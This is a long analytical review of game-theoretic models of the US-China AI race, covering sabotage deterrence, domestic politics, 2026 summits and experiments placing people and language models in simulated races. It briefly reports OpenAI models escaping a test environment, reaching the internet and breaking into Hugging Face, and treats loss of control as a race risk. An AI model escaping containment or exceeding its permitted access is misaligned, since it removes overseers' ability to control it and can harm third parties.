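Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. For much of their paper, they grant that the first state to control artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive advantage. They list catastrophes that a race makes more likely: AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever holds it, a preventive war, a breakdown of institutions under rapid change, and a slow transfer of power to machines as competitors increasingly rely on them. Technical work on making AI do what its users want directly addresses only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and habits that take time to form.

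They also dispute the idea that faster AI development brings safety sooner by giving researchers better systems to study. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each system before they face a more dangerous one. And tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

Their argument changes the payoffs as follows. They stress that the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

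| | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is too weak to support restraint. A state gets 3 against a cautious rival whether it races or holds back, but against a hasty rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that doubted its rival even slightly would therefore race.

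Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table favors racing more than their argument does, because it subtracts the dangers only when both states race. If one racer is enough to create those dangers, the payoff for racing alone falls to 2 and the payoff for restraining alone falls to −1. The game is then a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no government is ever in that situation, partly because its own restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

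A self-accelerating project also makes it less likely that anyone wins. A decisive advantage requires some person or government to keep control of the AI, and control is hardest when each system builds the next within weeks.

### Stopping the leader by sabotage

A state that expects a rival to dominate it can act first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, others sabotage it. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or eventually bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from making the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes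 mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, in which states might hold back their own projects to avoid provoking others.

In the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, a state that races against a cautious rival gains 1.6 and loses 1. If sabotage had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of cancelling that gain, the state would no longer benefit from racing alone. The threat of sabotage could therefore partly substitute for a treaty, without either side having to trust the other.

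Delaney estimates how likely this is, with China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each part is more likely than not.

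Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to strike, since superintelligence would emerge through many small steps. In an earlier essay, he and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia. He adds that Cold War deterrence rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas this scheme depends on both being ready to do so.

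AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would also find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to delay AI but not halt it, because an attack on a data centre leaves better algorithms untouched. They also fear that a mistaken report about a secret project could lead to a missile strike. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

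Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. They regard sabotage of a bid for dominance as self-defence. Delaney also thinks vague limits can deter. Russia does not know which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. These replies make quiet cyberattacks a more credible threat than missile strikes, but a well-defended project could survive cyberattacks more easily.

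Under this scheme, anyone who wants sabotage to remain possible should want data centres to stay vulnerable and to be far from cities. Delaney even lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the measures that follow from it. But a laboratory that is open to sabotage is also open to theft, which spreads the dangerous model instead of stopping it.

### Root's sequence of games

In Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, the threat of sabotage works best if nobody carries it out. Root models a worse outcome in a June 2026 RAND paper. The United States and China first play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Sabotage has the same role in this model as racing has in the other RAND model.

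Root then makes the game more realistic, first by adding "wonder weapons", destabilising arms that a breakthrough in AI might produce, and then by adding repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Repeated play usually makes restraint easier, but it probably doesn't here because a wonder weapon or a first strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate.

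Only the last addition points the other way. When Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems, conditions for cooperation can appear. States that would tolerate a risk once may not tolerate it repeatedly. The cooperation Root has in mind supports non-proliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading, which two states could agree on while still competing hard with each other.

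### Small advantages and large beliefs

If the first state's advantage is small or brief, as when capabilities spread quickly, the prisoner's dilemma can disappear. Abraham and colleagues set out a condition for racing to be dominant. In the RAND example with a racing cost of 1, it requires first place to be worth over 5 more than second. Suppose being ahead is worth 8 a year. Racing is then dominant only if the advantage lasts more than seven and a half months. A two-year advantage is worth 16, so both states race. A six-month advantage is worth 4, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

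Governments, however, act on what they believe about the advantage, and even a weak belief can be enough to make them race. Suppose a government thinks first place is almost certainly worth only 2 more than second, but sees a small chance that it is worth 100 more. Once that chance passes about 3 per cent, racing is dominant again. Showing that a decisive advantage is improbable therefore does not show that a cautious government should ignore it. The dangers of the race give sceptics a better argument. If the improbable case also raised the harm done by racing from 1 to 30, as it might if the AI were powerful enough to disarm a great power, the small chance would add more to the harm than to the gain, and the state would hold back as long as it trusted its rival.

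Even a government that thinks the advantage is small may still race if it expects its rival to. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage as itself a cause of a dangerous race. Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he judges that neither government yet sees sudden defeat approaching.

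In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Frelinger and Mueller would neither speed AI up nor slow it down. Like Mazarr, they want the United States to become harder to defeat by surprise, with AI infrastructure that can survive an attack and defences that can adapt to new weapons. A state can take these measures without trusting its rival, and they leave it better off if it comes second. They also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so a government that relies on them gives up part of the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

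## Whether states are the players and want the same thing

The first premise of the race argument, that states set the pace of AI development and that each wants to be ahead, is open to doubt on both points. Models of the race give the United States one set of payoffs and China another. But companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the American AI systems, and the president, his departments, Congress and voters disagree about how far to restrain those companies.

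### One player, one ranking

A model that treats a state as one player assumes that the state can rank every outcome from best to worst and acts on that ranking. A group may have no such ranking even when each of its members does. Suppose three factions in a government must choose between racing, a weak agreement on testing and a full pause.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
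|---|---|---|---|
| Industry officials | Race | Testing | Pause |
| Diplomats | Testing | Pause | Race |
| Safety officials | Pause | Race | Testing |

The safety officials put testing last because they think a weak agreement would give false comfort. Of the three factions, two prefer racing to testing, two prefer testing to a pause, and two prefer a pause to racing. The government's choice then depends on the order in which it compares the options, and no set of payoffs can represent its preferences. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

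Treating a state as a single player does no harm when its factions rank the outcomes the same way, as they mostly do in a country under invasion, or when one person decides and the others obey. It also works when domestic politics is messy but always produces the same response to the same foreign move, since a rival can then predict what the state will do without understanding its politics.

Even when one person decides, that person's payoffs may differ from the country's. In a repeated game, the threat of later retaliation can sustain restraint. President Trump leaves office in January 2029, so his successor would have to deal with any retaliation after that.

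### Who sets the pace

In January 2026, Amodei named AI companies as one of the risks of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons, including that the companies control large data centres, train the leading models and know most about how to use them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals".

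Governments still control much of what the companies need, including export licences, public contracts and permission to build. They can also block products. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that earlier in 2026 the US government invoked national security to block powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies complied until the government reversed its orders. The orders delayed the releases, but a company can continue its research while a release is on hold.

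Treating the United States as one player also hides how much of the pressure on each American company comes from other American companies. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B and five months ahead of the best Chinese company. If A delays its next model by two months, it loses first place to B but is still three months ahead of the Chinese company. If an American law delayed both A and B by two months, A would stay ahead of both B and the Chinese company. To delay that long without losing first place, A needs its own government to restrain B but does not need China's consent.

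The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes the AI race as a collective action problem both among companies and among countries. The remedies differ because a government can impose a rule on its own companies, but no one can impose a rule on the United States and China. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust officials might not permit competing companies to coordinate their pace on their own.

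### Games at home and abroad

In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as two games played at once. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must also win support at home from a legislature, government departments or the public. Putnam called the agreements that could win this support a country's *win-set*. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

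Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose China and the United States are bargaining over how many months of lead the United States would keep. China would accept up to four, and a president acting alone would accept two or more, so they could agree on any figure from two to four. If Congress must approve the deal and insists on at least three and a half, the range narrows to between three and a half and four. The president then gets better terms, because he can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything less. Domestic opposition can therefore help a negotiator, but only if it leaves terms that the other side would accept. If Congress insists on five months, there is no deal.

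A government may also break a promise it meant to keep because it cannot win enough support at home, which Putnam called *involuntary defection*. In the stag hunt from the RAND model, with a racing cost of 3, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 53 per cent likely to do the same. China might think there is an 80 per cent chance that the US president means his promise and, if he does, a 60 per cent chance that Congress and the next president will honour it. The combined chance is 48 per cent, which is below the threshold, so China would race even though it thought the president was probably sincere.

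Divisions at home can also help states reach an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that a faction in each country already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it without foreign pressure. American company leaders who want a slowdown could be such a faction, if China offered something that strengthened their case in Washington.

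A government can also try to influence politics in its rival's capital. In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, November 2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Xi's officials now need to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team.

An argument for cooperation that wins support at home may alienate the other state. In his September essay, Amodei asked for coordination with China but also called the country authoritarian and a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci objects that nobody can expect China to negotiate on those terms. But Amodei also had to persuade Americans who fear China, and they would hardly trust a proposal that ignored their fear.

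### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, connected to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories, while the Institute for Progress counts over 1,300. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

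The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. As Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research, not to pause or slow today's models. Altman, who did not sign, said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down, but in a way that did not feel like collusion or *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

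Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and called for a slowdown. It proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him explaining that the evaluators could then check the company's safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

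Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* compares the replies. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the proposal on evaluators. Musk, who agreed with Amodei, wanted competitors to examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own plan for a standards body that would test new models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, though he said the details needed working through. The four men agreed on the direction but had not agreed on how much slower to go or who would decide.

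President Trump rejected AI oversight at the United Nations on 22 September, saying "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, which he also dismissed. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he had just rejected.

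### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. They had already agreed in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. In Washington, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

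*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' accounts of these points, which are nearly identical and mention no limit on development. The accounts differ over the name of the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI".

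On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In speeches reported in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, and Trump repeated that he would not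 allow rules that suppressed AI. As of early December, they are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

The new chip limits came three days before a summit meant to improve relations. The Bloomberg report attributes them to divisions within the administration. Bessent had openly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, though after the summit he played this down in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who sees the United States as a single player would instead look for a strategy behind the timing, perhaps a wish to negotiate from strength. If Chinese officials mistake the outcome of a quarrel between departments for such a strategy, they will misjudge what the United States wants.

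Noahpinion's *How we can beat China* argues that the United States is too divided to compete as farsightedly as it did in the Cold War. That claim is probably too strong, since limits on chip exports have outlasted a change of president and party.

### What a two-state model misses

The main events fit a model with two states. Both governments let development continue and agreed only on matters that slowed neither of them much. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du give the usual explanation in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Neither government can stop first, because the American government fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and the Chinese government fears that slowing down would leave China further behind.

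This does not explain why the president turned down a request to prepare for a joint stop. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, both players prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so each should welcome tools that make joint restraint possible. A government that refuses them may rank the outcomes differently. Trump's UN speech suggests that he sees little danger and large benefits, which in the RAND model means a racing cost near or below zero. If the cost is below zero, the game is deadlock. Inspectors and treaties would not change such a government's choice, although evidence of danger might.

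David Sacks objected that the United States could neither trust China nor verify a deal. This objection makes more sense from someone who would like a joint slowdown if he could get one. Two members of the same administration have therefore given reasons that fit different games. Their statements are imperfect evidence of what they want, because AI is a major driver of the American economy and a president who sounded alarmed could frighten investors and weaken his position with Xi.

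A two-state model also leaves out companies that ask for restraint while they continue to race. These companies may be sincere, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone. In the example of the two villages on a lake, neither would build a treatment plant voluntarily, but both would vote for a law that required both to build.

A company could also make the same request to protect its profits. Suppose a testing rule would cost a large company 1 but keep out newcomers that would otherwise take 3 from its profits. The company would gain 2, so it would support the rule even if it thought the danger was imaginary. The Business Times reports that some people have dismissed the companies' warnings as advertising for their products, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

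Actions against a company's own interest are better evidence of its motives than essays. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which presumably reduced its sales, though the limit also drew attention to how powerful the model was. Giving evaluators access can embarrass a company but need not slow it down much. In June, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, under which Anthropic's own models would have to pass technical tests. None of this proves what his motives are, but a rule can reduce the danger regardless of who profits from it.

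ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies instead held each finished model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink.

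These are estimates of something nobody has tried, and a Chinese breakthrough during an American slowdown would invalidate them. If they are roughly right, the American government has room to show some restraint on its own but has chosen not to.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

American company leaders worry most that self-improving AI will escape human control. In the September essay *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that China's leaders have other priorities. Chinese companies also work on self-improvement, but they have less computing power and have advanced more slowly, so they think take-off is a long way off. Officials seem to agree, and they concentrate on securing supplies of chips and other inputs and on spreading AI through the economy.

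China's leaders worry most about political and social dangers. They do not want chatbots to contradict the official line on Taiwan, make users dependent on them, or help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Most new public models must therefore pass government tests before release, and developers must label AI-generated content. Chan asks why a government that sees no crisis coming would agree to slow down, especially when its companies are trying to catch up.

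He also sees signs of change. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the head of China's main security agency warned that enemies could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face incident widely, and Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, supports countries sharing information about risks, according to The Indian Express.

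There is also evidence that China wants the same prize as the United States. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, which can mean artificial general intelligence or merely AI with general uses. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a step towards superintelligence. The company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The state's third chip investment fund, founded in 2024, has 344 billion yuan.

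Spending on chips and data centres does not show which goal a country is pursuing, because it needs them both to use AI widely and to build superintelligence. Official targets are more informative. The AI+ Initiative of 2025 aims for AI agents and similar products to reach over 70 per cent use by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. These targets, and the lack of a state project to pool computing power, suggest that the government is chiefly pursuing adoption, while some of the country's leading companies aim for more than that.

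That difference may not last, because both governments' aims depend partly on where they stand in the race. According to Chan, Chinese officials are relaxed about self-improvement because they think it is far away, and they think so partly because their companies are short of chips. If China made enough advanced chips of its own, or saw American companies approaching take-off, its government might start to want what the American companies want.

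### When one state seeks superintelligence and the other seeks adoption

The RAND model can show what happens if the two states have different aims. Suppose the seeker values first place at 10 and second place at 2, as before. The adopter expects to gain mainly from using AI, so it cares less about who builds superintelligence and values first place at 7 and second place at 6. Each state loses 1 if either races. The adopter loses another 0.5 when it races, because it must divert chips from its factories and hospitals. As before, a state that holds back against a racing rival has a 30 per cent chance of being first.

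| Payoffs (seeker, adopter) | Adopter holds back | Adopter races |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker holds back | 6, 6.5 | 3.4, 5.2 |
| Seeker races | 6.6, 5.3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever the other does, the seeker does better by racing and the adopter by holding back, so only the seeker races. This isn't a collective action problem, because the seeker gets its best outcome and only the adopter would prefer joint restraint. Political scientists call it a *suasion game*, in which a dissatisfied player has to persuade a satisfied one with threats or payments. The adopter could offer trade concessions worth 1 in exchange for the seeker holding back. The seeker would then get 7 instead of 6.6, and the adopter 5.5 instead of 5.3.

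The seeker may not know whether its rival is an adopter or another seeker. Suppose it fears disaster more, so that racing lowers each state's payoff by 2. The seeker would then get 5.6 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, and because the adopter never races, it could safely hold back. But if it mistook the adopter for another seeker, it would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 80 per cent likely to do the same. If it thought the chance was lower, it would race even though the adopter was not racing.

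The seeker can also turn the adopter into a rival. The adopter accepts second place only as long as it expects to use what the winner builds. If the seeker seems likely to withhold the technology or use it for coercion, second place might be worth 3 to the adopter instead of 6. If racing again lowers a state's payoff by 1, the adopter gets 3.5 by racing against the seeker and 3.2 by holding back, so it races too. The seeker's payoff then falls from 6.6 to 5. Both states would now prefer joint restraint, which would give the seeker 6 and the adopter 5, so they face a collective action problem even though the technology and its dangers haven't changed.

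In this example the change comes when the adopter values second place at less than 4.5. Export controls and speeches about dominance make second place worth less to China, and a credible promise to share the benefits would make it worth more. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports Xi's statement in July that no single country should dominate AI, which suggests that he already takes the possibility seriously.

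A country can cause harm by adopting AI even if it isn't seeking superintelligence. Rapidly putting AI agents into its power grid and armed forces can cause accidents that spread abroad, and Chinese companies' open models can help criminals anywhere. The Indian Express reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Joint restraint on superintelligence would not remove these dangers.

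### Countries outside the race

Some other countries can speed up or slow down both the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept the most advanced of these machines out of China since 2019. The suppliers could in principle sell to both sides on the condition that both follow safety rules, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and all of the suppliers would lose business. McFaul warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break between the American and Chinese chip industries would hurt firms in Taiwan.

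Most other countries bear the risk of the race without affecting its pace. Before the UN meetings in September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed.

A race can be bad for countries outside it even when it leaves the racers better off. Suppose two states each gain 5 by speeding up, and each adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 100 for every country. If both race, each gains 5 and has an expected loss of 4, so each is better off by 1 than if neither had raced. The two states have no collective action problem between them. But 20 other countries gain nothing and have an expected loss of 4 each, or 80 in total.

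These countries could afford to pay the racers to stop. With these numbers, paying each racer a little over 3 only if it holds back would be enough, whatever the other racer did. Split evenly among the 20 countries, the total comes to about 0.3 each. But each country would rather leave the payment to the other 19, so the countries outside the race have a collective action problem of their own.

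## What experiments with people and language models show

The players in the models described so far calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. Real people may behave differently, so a few researchers have put people, and more recently language models, into simulated AI races.

### A race between two people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published the most direct experiment in July 2026, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an expected length of nine.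 Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose Unsafe half the time. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback.

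Each round is a deadlock, so a dilemma can appear only over the whole race. Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings for players who never change their choice:

| Highest risk of setback | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

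If players never changed their choice, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the highest risk were between about 13 and 51 per cent, and no group faced a risk in that range. Players who can change their choice have a stronger incentive to choose Unsafe. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a highest risk of 60 per cent, that choice carries a 7 per cent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103.

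### What the players did

The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the highest risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the highest risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing the first results, they added the group with a 10 per cent risk. Its members chose Unsafe more often, but they took part later, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent risk. The difference in choices was not statistically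 significant after adjustment for nationality and other traits.

The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Six versions of a regression estimated what made an Unsafe choice more likely:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.61 to 0.86 | Significant in all four versions that include it |
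| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.21 to 0.29 | Significant in one version of three |
| Each step ahead of the rival, on average | 0.07 to 0.11 | Not significant |
| Each step ahead, when both had just chosen Safe | −0.24 to −0.30 | Significant in one version of two |

The first coefficient means that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after the rival chose Safe would choose it about 65 to 70 per cent of the time after the rival chose Unsafe.

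Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined towards Unsafe play from the start, rather than a reaction to the rival. A second type of regression, which allows for such differences between pairs, gave a coefficient of 0.28, just short of statistical significance. Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker. It appears mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and there it is significant in only one version (p = 0.048). In the same version, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that players match their rivals than to the formal result that a capable player who has fallen behind will gamble.

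The design also limits what the experiment can show about AI, because each player's risk fell on that player alone. A reckless rival could take the prize but could not cause a disaster that ruined both players. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people ignore the part of a shared risk that falls on others.

Only winners and tied players faced a setback in the game, so a player could sometimes expect to earn more by losing. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a player who stayed half a step behind a rival who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn 16.6, while a player who matched that rival would expect 6.8. In a real race between states, a worldwide disaster would also harm the states that came second.

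### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, 2026), a follow-up released in August, tested seven language models in the same race. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates were 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Google Gemini models.

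The next table compares people and three of the language models with an evolutionary model of the game, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Highest risk of setback | Evolutionary model | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% | 12% | 58% | 100% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% | 15% | 57% | 54% |

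The evolutionary model predicts that Unsafe play will collapse at the highest risk, but people's choices hardly changed. Domingos and Han could fit their model to the human data only by letting strategies spread almost regardless of their payoffs. Formal models of races often have sharp thresholds like this one, and the experiment suggests that people may not notice when they cross them.

Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. Its overall rate suggests that it also nearly always chose Safe at 60 per cent. Of the policies that never vary, this one gives two copies the highest combined payoff, because joint Unsafe play yields more than joint Safe play only at the lowest risk. But a copy is an unusually predictable rival, and these games do not show what the model would do against a different one.

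The average rates also don't show how uniform each model's play was. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, and 95 per cent of those by GPT-5-nano fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but over half its games fitted none of the patterns. A researcher who used one model to represent a population would miss most of the variety in how people play, even if the average was right.

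The best predictor of the next choice also differed. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the player's position in the race for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

A short instruction could outweigh all of this. In some games, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

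Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. These results do not establish whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and the risk was again private.

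It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full test of understanding only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model from Alibaba that was not one of the seven. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those that required it to update the state of the race after a move. A model that loses track of who is ahead may still make choices that look strategic.

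### Language models as advisers

An official deciding whether to race might ask a language model for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what 15 models from 2024 and 2025 recommend in 1,535 dangerous situations, each fitting one of six simple games. In one situation, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment.

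When copies of one model advised both sides, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of all situations. They did so in 57 per cent of stag hunts and 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, the game that Cobben and colleagues associate with races for capability. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached that outcome 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent, DeepSeek V3.2 8 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent.

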